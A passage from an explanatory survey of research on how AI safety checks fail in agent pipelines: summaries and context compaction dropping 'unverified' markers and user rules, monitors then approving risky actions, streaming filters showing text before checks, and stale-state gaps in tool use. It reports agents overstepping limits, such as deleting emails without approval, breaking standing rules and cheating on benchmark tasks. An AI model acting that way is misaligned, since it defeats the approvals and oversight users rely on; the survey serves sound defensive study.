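| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the marker raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. These monitors approved claims about as often when the note didn't mention verification as when it confirmed verification.

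Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the marker. Most of the others approved the actions even when the note marked the authorization as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B, an extreme case, approved 4% of the actions when the note contained no claim of authorization and 99% when it contained one marked unverified. Preserving the verification status perfectly would not help a pipeline with such a monitor.

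The unmarked note also omits the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the monitor receives neither the source nor the status. A further test, in which the note described the authorization only as "requester-reported", helps to separate the two. Llama approved 19% of the actions with that wording, so naming a source was enough to keep its approval rate low. But a source is not a reliable substitute for a status, because Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87%, against 16% when the note said "UNVERIFIED". (This last figure is not 9% because Hu ran Qwen2.5-14B at lower numerical precision here.)

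The effect was smaller on requests that Hu did not write. WildGuard is a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and ATBench contains safe and unsafe actions by agents. For these, both notes said a supervisor reported the authorization, and only the marker differed. Averaged over nine open models, removing the marker raised approval from 22.5% to 29.8% on WildGuard's harmful prompts and from 62.9% to 73.5% on ATBench's unsafe actions. Clearly harmful requests are less likely to depend on permission, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

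### How summaries and memory notes lose the status

Hu then tested whether ordinary stages remove the marker without being told to. Five models summarized notes containing an unverified claim, and five models compressed such notes for storage in an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether a later reader could still tell that the claim was unverified.

The summarizers lost the status completely in 10–13% of 60 summaries. Nearly all of these losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost it in five to seven of its 12 summaries. The other four models together lost it once in 48 summaries. Memory compression lost it far more often, from 36% of the time for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had not lost it in any of its summaries, so a team can't assume that a model that keeps the status in one stage will keep it in another.

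The original note said that the authorization was unverified. In one of the summaries that omitted this, the authorization became a reason to act: "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

Hu next connected the stages. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized each note, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary, and one of three monitors decided whether to approve the action. The monitors approved 0% to 5% of risky actions with the marker in place and 57% to 81% after the two rewrites. They also refused 47% to 100% of 16 safe, routine requests, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar, with the marker in place, and none after the rewrites. Losing the marker therefore made the monitors more likely to approve both safe and risky requests, and they distinguished the two poorly with or without it.

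Hu also replaced the weak summarizer with Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the share of notes that kept wording about the status from 59% to 98%. Approval of risky actions fell only from 58% to 48% for one monitor and from 53% to 43% for another, although both had approved at most 4% of the actions when they saw the original marker. In typical notes, the summarizer wrote in the main sentence that the action "is authorized and within policy" and added a short remark at the end, "Verification not available." A keyword search would find the remark, but it no longer clearly applies to the authorization.

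Position may not be the whole explanation, because rewriting also changed the notes' length and tone. Hu put the status back either at the end of the note or directly beside the claim. Placing it beside the claim lowered approval more for all three monitors, but only four notes per monitor still contained a claim to place it beside.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Asking for a summary that preserved the status solved it for Llama and Mistral but only partly for the Qwen models. Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorization worked for two Qwen models, made a smaller one worse, and caused Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Writing the status as a separate data field did not guarantee that summaries would keep it either. Qwen2.5-7B kept the field in more than 80% of its summaries. Llama kept it in 10%, although it had preserved the same information every time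 when it was in ordinary prose.

The exact rates should not be applied to current systems. Hu wrote only 56 test items, and nine of the eleven monitors were open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The monitors could also only approve or refuse, whereas a working system could let them ask for proof.

Longer chains change the claims as well as their status. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims that lacked sufficient evidence through five agents in a row. They asked each agent for a "concise verified summary", although no agent could verify anything. When one model filled all five positions, 74.7% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent and 62.7% after the fifth. If each agent had independently preserved 74.7% of the claims it received, only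 about 23% would have survived all five (0.747⁵), so the errors clustered, as they did in repeated editing. With a different model in each position, 31.3% survived. When a record of source and support status travelled with each claim, about 96% survived in both cases. All five models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters).

### Why a trusted interface adds no evidence

A claim can also gain status on its way through a system. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe how this happens when one language model consults another through a tool:

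1. An agent asks a tool called "risk expert" how risky a task is.
2. The tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers "High risk".
3. The software records the answer as a tool result, in the same way as a reading from a sensor or a row from a database.
4. The agent treats the answer as an observed fact and bases its decision on it.

Nobody has observed anything in these four steps. The second model produced a guess, and the software filed it where observations belong.

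Romanchuk and Bondar define the *warrant* of a claim as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step can strengthen the warrant only by adding a new observation or a newly validated rule. *Semantic laundering* occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and gains a stronger status without either. The claim may be true, but the system's evidence does not justify its new status.

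A second agent that "validates" the first agent's work can have the same effect. If it replies that the analysis is correct and the software then changes the claim's status to "validated", one model's statement becomes evidence for another's. Romanchuk and Bondar's main theorem is that this circular support is unavoidable if a system treats statements by agents and tools as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets models' statements affect a claim's status. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and the paper contains no experiments, but it does identify the design choice that causes the problem.

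The paper's further conclusion, that better models can't help because a model's output is never an observation, is too strong if "evidence" has its usual meaning. Suppose a validator approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A claim with a 50% chance of being true has an 82% chance after approval. But if the validator makes the same mistakes as the first model and approves 90% of false claims too, the chance stays at 50%. The support comes from the validator's measured ability to tell true claims from false ones, and passing through a tool adds none. An accurate record would therefore name the model that checked the claim and the source it checked against, instead of just marking the claim "validated".

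Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling each tool by what it does. *Observers* report the state of the world, *computations* transform existing observations by fixed rules, and *generators* produce new statements. Only observers and computations may supply observations. Labelling the tool is not enough for an agent's memory. A database query is normally an observer, but if the database stores notes that a language model wrote, the query establishes only that the note exists. Each stored note therefore has to keep its own label, which is the purpose of typed memory.

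Uncertainty can also be lost in a handoff. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a web-search agent that was unsure which founder a question meant and how to compare two dates. Its final answer stated the comparison confidently, so a verifier that received only the answer had no reason to ask for clarification.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff note can mention a problem without preserving the instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to an outside vendor. A reviewing agent correctly finds that a security review is necessary and that nobody has approved it. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

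According to Sun and colleagues, a note about such an obstacle needs to state that work must stop, what would allow it to resume, who can give permission, and what the agent may do in the meantime. In their tests on simulated office tasks, the reviewer had always identified the obstacle correctly, but after several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented it as a reason to stop.

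The researchers tested a repair by giving each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to an agent twice. The agent requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of the runs. Adding all four pieces of information to the handoffs reduced this rate to zero. Leaving out the explicit statement to stop raised it to 7%, while leaving out any one of the other three did not affect whether the agent requested the action.

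The agent's instructions were partly responsible for the link between wording and action, because they told it to treat the note as authoritative and to carry on if the note contained only a caveat. The 85.2% therefore describes an agent that follows its notes closely. When the agent was also told to check for authorization, it requested the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, although the notes were just as damaged. A team that looked only at the final action would conclude that the handoff was sound and might pass the same note to another agent without that instruction.

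*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other studies from 2026 found similar losses. In one, handoff summaries kept facts but dropped the limits on how the next agent could use them. In another, the measured weakening of facts about policy rose from 0% when a single agent did the whole task to 85% when a coordinating agent divided it among others.

### Rules that disappear in compaction

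An agent can lose a rule without handing its work to anyone else. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the software that runs the agent usually replaces the older history with a short summary, a step called compaction. The summary is a handoff from the agent to itself, and the agent can no longer see anything the summary omits.

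*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a standing rule after their history is compacted. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. A program judged compliance from the action the agent tried to take, for instance by checking the address on an email. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule in any run. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

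In Chen's tests, agents broke a rule only when the summary had dropped it. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compacted histories. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Agents that had never seen the rule carried out the forbidden request in 47% of runs, so an agent that had lost its rule behaved much like one that never had it.

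To find out whether the summary or the agent mattered more, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote summaries that kept the rules. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. The choice of summarizer affected the violation rate about twice as much as the choice of agent. Averaged over agents, the rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. The agent still makes a considerable difference, so the table doesn't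 fully support Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent does not.

The kind of rule mattered too. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for rules against plainly dangerous actions, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse dangerous actions, but a company's own rules exist only in the text that the software compresses. A safety test that covers only well-known dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

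Chen set tight limits on summary length, which makes losses more likely. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied rules that users give in conversation. In one experiment, modelled on a reported incident, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the user's condition.

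Wang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, which later work cites as COMPINT. They inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of the rules, though results varied widely. Two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost nothing, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, where a rule from the beginning may look irrelevant by the end. But losses were also high for 126 rules that occurred naturally in programming tasks, of which no method kept more than 28.6%.

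### Good scores with missing rules

Larger models doing realistic work also lose rules, even when their results don't suffer. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from early 2026 on long tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding computer programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction occurred early and often or late and rarely. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on the research papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

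The program-building task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, and by the tenth, 1.93 were missing. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a dropped rule can't be recovered. The instructions for writing the summary had explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

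Across all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries contained 83% of the rules, GPT-5.4's 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 9%. Because the models differed so widely, the 17% average that Salle and colleagues cite from COMPINT does not describe compaction in general.

Scores can stay high after a compaction because the agent's work is in files, so it can open the half-finished program and see what remains to be done. But it can't recover an instruction like "do not use the internet" from the program's code. The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, with 269 user requirements in total. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requests for features but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Overall, they kept 81% of the requirements, partly because requests for features were the largest group.

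A lost rule does not always lead to a violation. In the program-building task, agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, the figures were 7 of 24 and 26 of 137, counting only requirements that became relevant again. As expected, violations were more common when the summary had dropped the rule, but both differences could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it had already broken a rule before the first compaction.

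These results are compatible with Chen's because the two studies gave the agents different opportunities to go wrong. A lost rule causes harm only if a situation arises in which the rule matters and the agent is inclined to do what it forbids. Chen's sessions always ended with a forbidden request, but in the real sessions, half of the dropped requirements never became relevant again. Chen's 30% is therefore an estimate of the risk when the rule is needed, and it would greatly overstate the rate of violations in everyday use.

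### Keeping rules outside the summary

Because summaries can lose rules, the software in Chen's method, *constraint pinning*, stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens to the context each time. The agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

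Pinning works only for rules that the software can find and quote. Wang and colleagues tested that step by having a small model read each user message and add any rule to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of session. Models chose the action that followed the rule in 93% to 96% of test questions when the list was attached to the summary, and in about 54% when it was not. Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

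An agent can still break a rule that is in its context. In the email experiment, repeating the user's condition immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. Where a mistake would be serious, it would be safer to build the deletion tool so that it cannot run until the software has recorded the user's approval.

The software also has to track when a rule ends. If the user says "don't delete anything until I tell you to" and later says "go ahead", a pinned list that still contains only the first message will give the agent an outdated ban after every compaction. Deleting the rule at the first sign of permission is risky too, because "go ahead" may cover only ten emails, not the whole inbox. The stored rule should therefore include who set it, what it covers and what would end it, and any change should cite the message that justified it.

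## Can the gap open when nothing rewrites the text?

A stored rule can go out of date even if its text never changes, for example when the user later says "go ahead". Timing alone can open the same gap for any checked text, because a reader may start using it before the check ends, or the facts behind it may change after it passes.

### Reading an answer before the check ends

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. This spares the reader a long wait, but a check on the whole answer can't start until the last word is on the screen. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period in which unsafe text may already be visible the *exposure window*.

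A service can close this window by holding text back until it has passed the check. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, holding back 50 tokens delays the text by half a second, 200 tokens by two seconds, and a complete answer of 1,000 tokens by ten seconds. The check itself adds to the delay.

Commercial software can check text before or after the reader receives it, and the default varies by product. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding checks to language models. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, streaming sends text in chunks of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) by default, and the reader receives each chunk before the checks run on it. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the reader already has the text. Changing the `stream_first` setting reverses the order.

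Microsoft and Amazon hold text back by default and offer an "asynchronous" mode that shows it immediately. In this mode, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the filter reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the message that stops the answer refers to roughly 990 characters the user has already received. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces part of a text, but by the time the check finds a phone number, the software has already sent it.

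### Checking by token, sentence or whole answer

A check that runs more often can stop a bad answer sooner, but it has less text to evaluate. The table compares three schedules for an answer of 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, written at 100 tokens a second. It assumes that text appears only after it passes and that each check takes 36 milliseconds.

| When the check runs | Number of checks | Wait for the first words | What the first check receives |
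|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 160 | 0.05 seconds | One word or part of a word |
| After every sentence | 16 | 0.14 seconds | One sentence |
| After the whole answer | 1 | 1.64 seconds | The complete answer |

Checking every token at that speed would take almost six seconds in total, although the model needs only 1.6 seconds to write the answer. Token checks therefore need a much faster classifier, and they have to work on unfinished text. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes a method for improving such checks, describes the basic design, in which after each token the guard model reads the user's question and everything written so far, then either lets the answer continue or blocks it.

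Kavumba and colleagues try to make up for this with StreamGuard, a guard model that forecasts how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. To create its training data, they cut answers off partway, had four language models write four continuations each, and averaged the harmfulness of the results. On 813 unsafe answers, the largest version intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. A comparable guard that checks whether an answer has already become unsafe missed 7.9%.

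"On time" here means by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, which is a generous standard. If a service shows every token immediately, a reader could see nearly all of that sentence even in a case counted as a success.

How much a check can establish from the beginning of an answer depends on the property it tests. Once a banned string has appeared, nothing the model adds will remove it, so the check can stop the answer there. A required warning may still come in the last line, so only a finished answer can fail for lacking it. Grounding is harder to judge from a partial answer. Suppose an answer begins, "The trial found no increase in bleeding," and continues, "This applies only to adults under 65." The source supports the two sentences together but not the first alone. A strict check would stop this correct answer after one sentence, while a lenient one would let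 through a sentence that misleads anyone who stops reading there.

Checks on chunks also need some earlier text for context. NeMo Guardrails starts each check with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so it can catch a banned string split across the two. But a grounding check can't identify who or what a pronoun refers to if that was mentioned further back.

### SentGuard

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, chose the sentence as a compromise. Their system works as follows:

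1. The model writes a sentence, which the software puts in a hidden buffer.
2. While the model writes the next sentence, the guard model judges the user's question together with the whole answer so far, including the hidden sentence.
3. If the text passes, the software displays the sentence. If it fails, the software stops the answer, and the reader never sees that sentence.

Yu and colleagues trained the guard on about 62,000 conversations, some complete and some cut off after a sentence. Including the partial ones raised the share of unsafe answers detected within the first two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. A guard model that does well on finished texts therefore may not do well on a stream.

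Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. One of the five came from the researchers' own dataset, which favours a model trained on similar data. On the other four, SentGuard detected an average of 90.7%, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token. Both wrongly flagged about 8% of safe answers on those four.

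The two-sentence limit is counted from the start of the answer, not from where the harmful text begins, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how much harmful text would reach a service's readers. If SentGuard catches an answer in its fifth sentence, just as the harm begins, the reader is unharmed but the answer counts as a miss. If it doesn't flag a harmful first sentence but flags the second, the answer counts as a success even though the reader has already seen the first.

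False alarms are a bigger problem in a stream than in a finished text because each sentence is another chance for one. A rate of 7.41% means the guard would interrupt about one safe answer in 13. On one benchmark, Safe-RLHF, the rate was 15.2%.

The buffer adds very little delay. An average answer in the test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. SentGuard checks one chunk while the model writes the next, so only the last check adds delay, as long as writing a chunk takes longer than checking it. In simulations, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second and 102.5 milliseconds at 320. These figures leave out the short wait for the first sentence, which the reader can't see until the model finishes it and the guard passes it.

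The design depends on sentence boundaries, which the software identifies by punctuation. Yu and colleagues point out that spoken output may have no such boundaries.

### Withdrawing text already shown

A service that shows text before checking it can still remove the text if the check fails. Microsoft recommends that developers who use the asynchronous filter add this step themselves, for example by redacting the text. Showing an error message or blocking later chunks does not remove text already on the screen.

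Quick removal can keep human readers from seeing most of a harmful output. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 1,000 characters in about two and a half seconds. If the app deletes the text then, most people will have read only about ten words. This helps less if the model writes slowly, if the harmful sentence comes first, or if a screen reader has already begun to speak it. Removal also protects people who open the conversation later.

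Deleting text can't make readers forget it or undo what they did because of it. A reader who saw "double the dose" may remember the instruction and not notice that it is gone. A visible correction, such as "The dose shown here a moment ago was wrong", is safer than an empty space.

Removal helps least when the reader is a program, because a program takes in a whole chunk at once and may have stored, forwarded or acted on it before the error arrives. A service can stream an answer to a person while making every program wait for the final verdict.

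### Facts that change between two steps

Waiting for the verdict does not help if the facts change afterwards. AI agents often run into this because they read something with one tool and rely on it when they use another. An agent may find a free hour in a shared calendar, spend a few seconds planning, and then book that hour even though a colleague has since taken it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of such tasks called TOCTOU-Bench. They started with 97 tasks from an existing collection, set in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. They removed tasks designed to test a different weakness and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then judged by hand whether an early step in each task read something that a later step assumed had not changed, and found a possible gap in 56. This count shows how common the pattern is but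 not how often anything goes wrong.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried to find the gaps automatically. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled each ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a dependent use, and a monitor watched for those pairs while the agent worked. The monitor detected 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. They explain that the tool descriptions don't show what the user wants. For example, whether reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky depends on whether the email mentions a free hour.

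Fusing tools worked better. A fused tool combines the check and the use in one operation, so the model doesn't run between them. This reduced the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. If colleagues change the calendar once a minute on average, the chance of a change during the gap falls from about 2.9% to 0.13%. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, but they are atomic in the strict file-system sense only if nobody else can change the calendar during the remaining 0.08 seconds. Fusing also requires someone to decide in advance what the tool should do with the result of the check, because the model doesn't process that result before the second step.

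The third measure had a model rewrite the user's request so that the agent would make safer plans. It reduced the number of plans with a gap only from 55 to 53. Together, the three measures lowered the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 55 plans the researchers had labelled by hand. The 12% probably includes only the gaps the monitor detected, since a monitor that finds 14% of 55 gaps would flag about eight runs.

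### Pages that change before a click

Web pages change without any help from other users. An agent that operates a browser takes a snapshot of the page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then applies the action to whatever the page has become. Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the thing that an action a refers to when the page is in state s, such as a particular button or price. If s₁ is the state at the check and s₂ the state at the use, the action goes wrong when

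s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

The second condition is needed because many changes are harmless. If a new photo loads at the bottom of the page, the state has changed, but the click still reaches the same button.

They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they had built and five real websites. The cases covered three kinds of change:

- *Layout*: an advertisement slides into the place of the link that the agent was about to click.
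- *Data*: a flight rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 has decided to buy.
- *Expiry*: a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three withstood the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine. Those three select a page element by its identity, while the seven click on a position on the screen. Selecting by identity protects against the element moving but not against its contents changing, just as a file descriptor does for a file.

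The researchers used their own pages and timed the changes to happen while the agent was planning, so the results show that the agents don't notice such changes. They don't measure how often an agent would meet one in everyday browsing.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a check just before execution. When the agent takes its snapshot, the browser begins to record changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If the software finds a change in this record at the time of the check, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

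This check was tested on one of the agents that had failed everywhere, with ten runs of each of the 14 cases. It cut the agent's failures from every case to none. Instructing the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from an old snapshot. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

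A window of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action, because browsers offer no way to freeze a page or to combine the two steps. To test the effect of this window, the researchers timed page changes to fall as close to the action as they could. The agent acted on an outdated page in 2 of 1,000 trials with one schedule and 3 of 1,000 with another. Changes that aren't deliberately timed should fall within the window even less often.

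### Stopping only for changes that matter

The browser check also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they measured only the failures the check prevented and the delay it added, not the unnecessary stops. On a page that updates every few seconds, an agent with this check might never get to act.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), another study of agents that operate a computer, uses a narrower test. It counts an action as stale only if the action was valid on the screen the agent observed and is no longer valid on the screen at execution. Applying this test requires a program that can determine which changes make an action invalid.

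Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much such a program helps. They tested 16 database operations, such as deleting a file that nothing refers to or granting a role that a manager has approved. Between the agent's decision and the operation, they changed the data, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. One safeguard blocked the operation if the record had changed at all. Another checked whether the conditions for the operation still held, such as whether the approval was still in force. Both blocked every unsafe operation, but the first also blocked 80% of the operations where the change was harmless, while the second blocked none of these.

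The second safeguard works only for conditions that somebody wrote down. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, the second safeguard let all five through, while the cruder one stopped three. A team that can't list every relevant condition may therefore prefer the cruder safeguard, despite its unnecessary stops.

Unlike a web page, a database lets a program include the condition in the same command as the change, which makes the check and the use atomic. When the researchers separated the two and forced a harmful change into the gap, 45.5% of all operations in the test were unsafe. When changes arrived at random times with the same setup, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe, so an ordinary test might well not reveal the flaw.

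Whether an agent retries after a block also depends on what the software tells it. In cases where retrying was never safe, four small models retried after 48.2% of blocks when the software told them only that the record had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when it told them which condition had failed and its current value.

### Approvals with an expiry date

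A system can estimate how long an approval will last instead of checking again. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings. A guard model approves each adjustment, but the system keeps changing before the approval arrives. In five simulated systems with no attacker, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the adjustments that were acceptable at the check were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

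The method estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change. Suppose an adjustment is acceptable only while the network loses at most 10% of its data. If the loss is 4% and has recently changed by about one percentage point per step, the approval should last six steps. If the adjustment would take effect after eight steps, the system uses a fallback. With this rule, the share of approvals that had expired by the time of use fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

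A rule could reach a low rate by rejecting almost everything. Shraga and colleagues tested for this in the sensor network, where their rule performed as well as having no expiry, while a fixed time limit did clearly worse. They didn't run that comparison in the other four systems. The approvals in the main experiment came from an exact formula, so the results show the effect of delay without a guard model's mistakes. The rule can fail if something changes suddenly after a quiet period.

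An approval's age is counted from when the system observed the facts, not from when the guard model reached its verdict. For a grounding check, that is when the service retrieved the source. If the service saved a web page on Monday and checked an answer against that copy on Friday, the verdict is already four days old when it is issued.

### Sources that go out of date

A grounding verdict can also become outdated because its source has changed. On two of the real websites in Jiang and colleagues' study, agents asked to report the current price of Apple shares or bitcoin gave a figure that the page had already replaced.

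The words "the current price" can come to refer to a different price, just as the pathname `/tmp/X` can come to refer to a different file. "The price was $500 at 10:04 on 3 March" refers to a fixed fact, so it stays true whatever happens later. Including the time in a claim is therefore an easy way to keep it grounded. Someone who wants to buy at 11:00 can see that the figure is nearly an hour old, although the claim still doesn't give them the price they need.

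Shraga and colleagues propose attaching a *freshness contract* to every approval. The contract records what the check compared, when the system observed the facts, when the approval expires or needs a new check, and what to do if it has lapsed. It covers actions but can be adapted to answers, as the two invented examples in the table show.

| Part of the contract | Price of a flight | Recommended dose |
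|---|---|---|
| What the check compared | The answer and the airline's page | The answer and the guideline's section on dosage |
| When the service retrieved the source | 10:04 today | 1 March |
| When to check again | Just before the customer pays | Before each delivery, if the guideline has changed |
| What to do if the claim no longer holds | Show the new price and ask the customer again | Withhold the answer and link to the new guideline |

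The contract matters most when a service stores approved answers and reuses them for later readers. An answer about a dose may pass validation on 1 March and go out unchanged in June, after the guideline's publisher has lowered the dose. The gap between check and use is then about three months, even though delivery takes a fraction of a second.

To find out whether a source has changed, the service can retrieve it again and compare it with the copy it used for the check. Comparing whole pages will flag every new advertisement. Comparing only the cited passage avoids that but can miss a retraction notice at the top of the page. Zheng and colleagues' two safeguards present the same choice. A sensible compromise is to compare the cited passage and look separately for a retraction, a correction or a new edition. If the passage has changed or the service finds any of these, it has to run the grounding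 check again.

Language models can't be relied on to notice outdated facts. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) points out that an agent with no sense of elapsed time may rely on old information for too long or needlessly look up facts that have not changed. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models detect that a later remark has made a stored fact obsolete without directly contradicting it. For example, an assistant may have stored that a user takes a blood thinner before she mentions that her doctor has switched her to a different treatment. The best model scored 55.2% overall, and models often retrieved the newer fact but failed to act on it. Ordinary software should therefore track dates and trigger the new check.

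A check at delivery can't cover what happens afterwards. A patient may print the answer about her dose and consult it a year later. The service can't update the printout, but it can show the guideline's date beside the dose and tell her where to find the current edition.

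## What can types and schemas guarantee?

Software can act on a freshness contract only if it can read the dates in it. A program can do little with "we looked at the guideline in early March", but it can use a field that must hold a calendar date to trigger a new check. A schema sets such requirements by formally describing which fields, types and values data may have. Enforcing a schema while a model writes prevents some bad outputs. Programmers can also use types to keep unchecked text out of later stages.

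### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that would break a required format before the software picks the next one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the usual loop:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far.
2. A program that knows the format, often called a grammar engine, marks the tokens that may come next. A token qualifies if at least one valid text begins with the text so far plus that token.
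3. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The software picks a token and adds it to the text.
6. The loop repeats until the software picks the end marker, which qualifies only when the text is already complete and valid.

Suppose the medicine service replaces the free-text cell in its table with a `risk` field that must contain "none", "raised" or "unknown". The reader is 72, and without this restriction the model would probably write "not enough data". The table below gives invented probabilities for the first token, treating each permitted value as a single token.

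| Next token | Probability from the model | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "not" (as in "not enough data") | 0.40 | 0 |
| "none" | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| "unknown" | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| "raised" | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| All other tokens | 0.15 | 0 |

The three permitted values had a total probability of 0.45, so the software divides each value's probability by 0.45. The field can no longer hold invented prose, but the most likely value is now "none", even though the model's original top-ranked answer meant much the same as "unknown". This happens because renormalizing raises the probabilities of all permitted tokens by the same factor, whatever the tokens mean. Listing the three values in the prompt should help, because the model can then assign "unknown" a higher probability from the start.

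### What the guarantee covers

After every step, the text can still be completed into a valid one, and the model can end it only when it is valid, so any finished output fits the schema. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, provided that the engine implements the whole schema and the output is finished. If the service stops the model at a length limit, the reader gets only the beginning of a valid text.

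Types and schemas guarantee only the form of an output. They rule out more when a field has a *closed* type, meaning that the schema fixes the permitted values in advance.

| Type of field | What it rules out | A wrong value that still passes |
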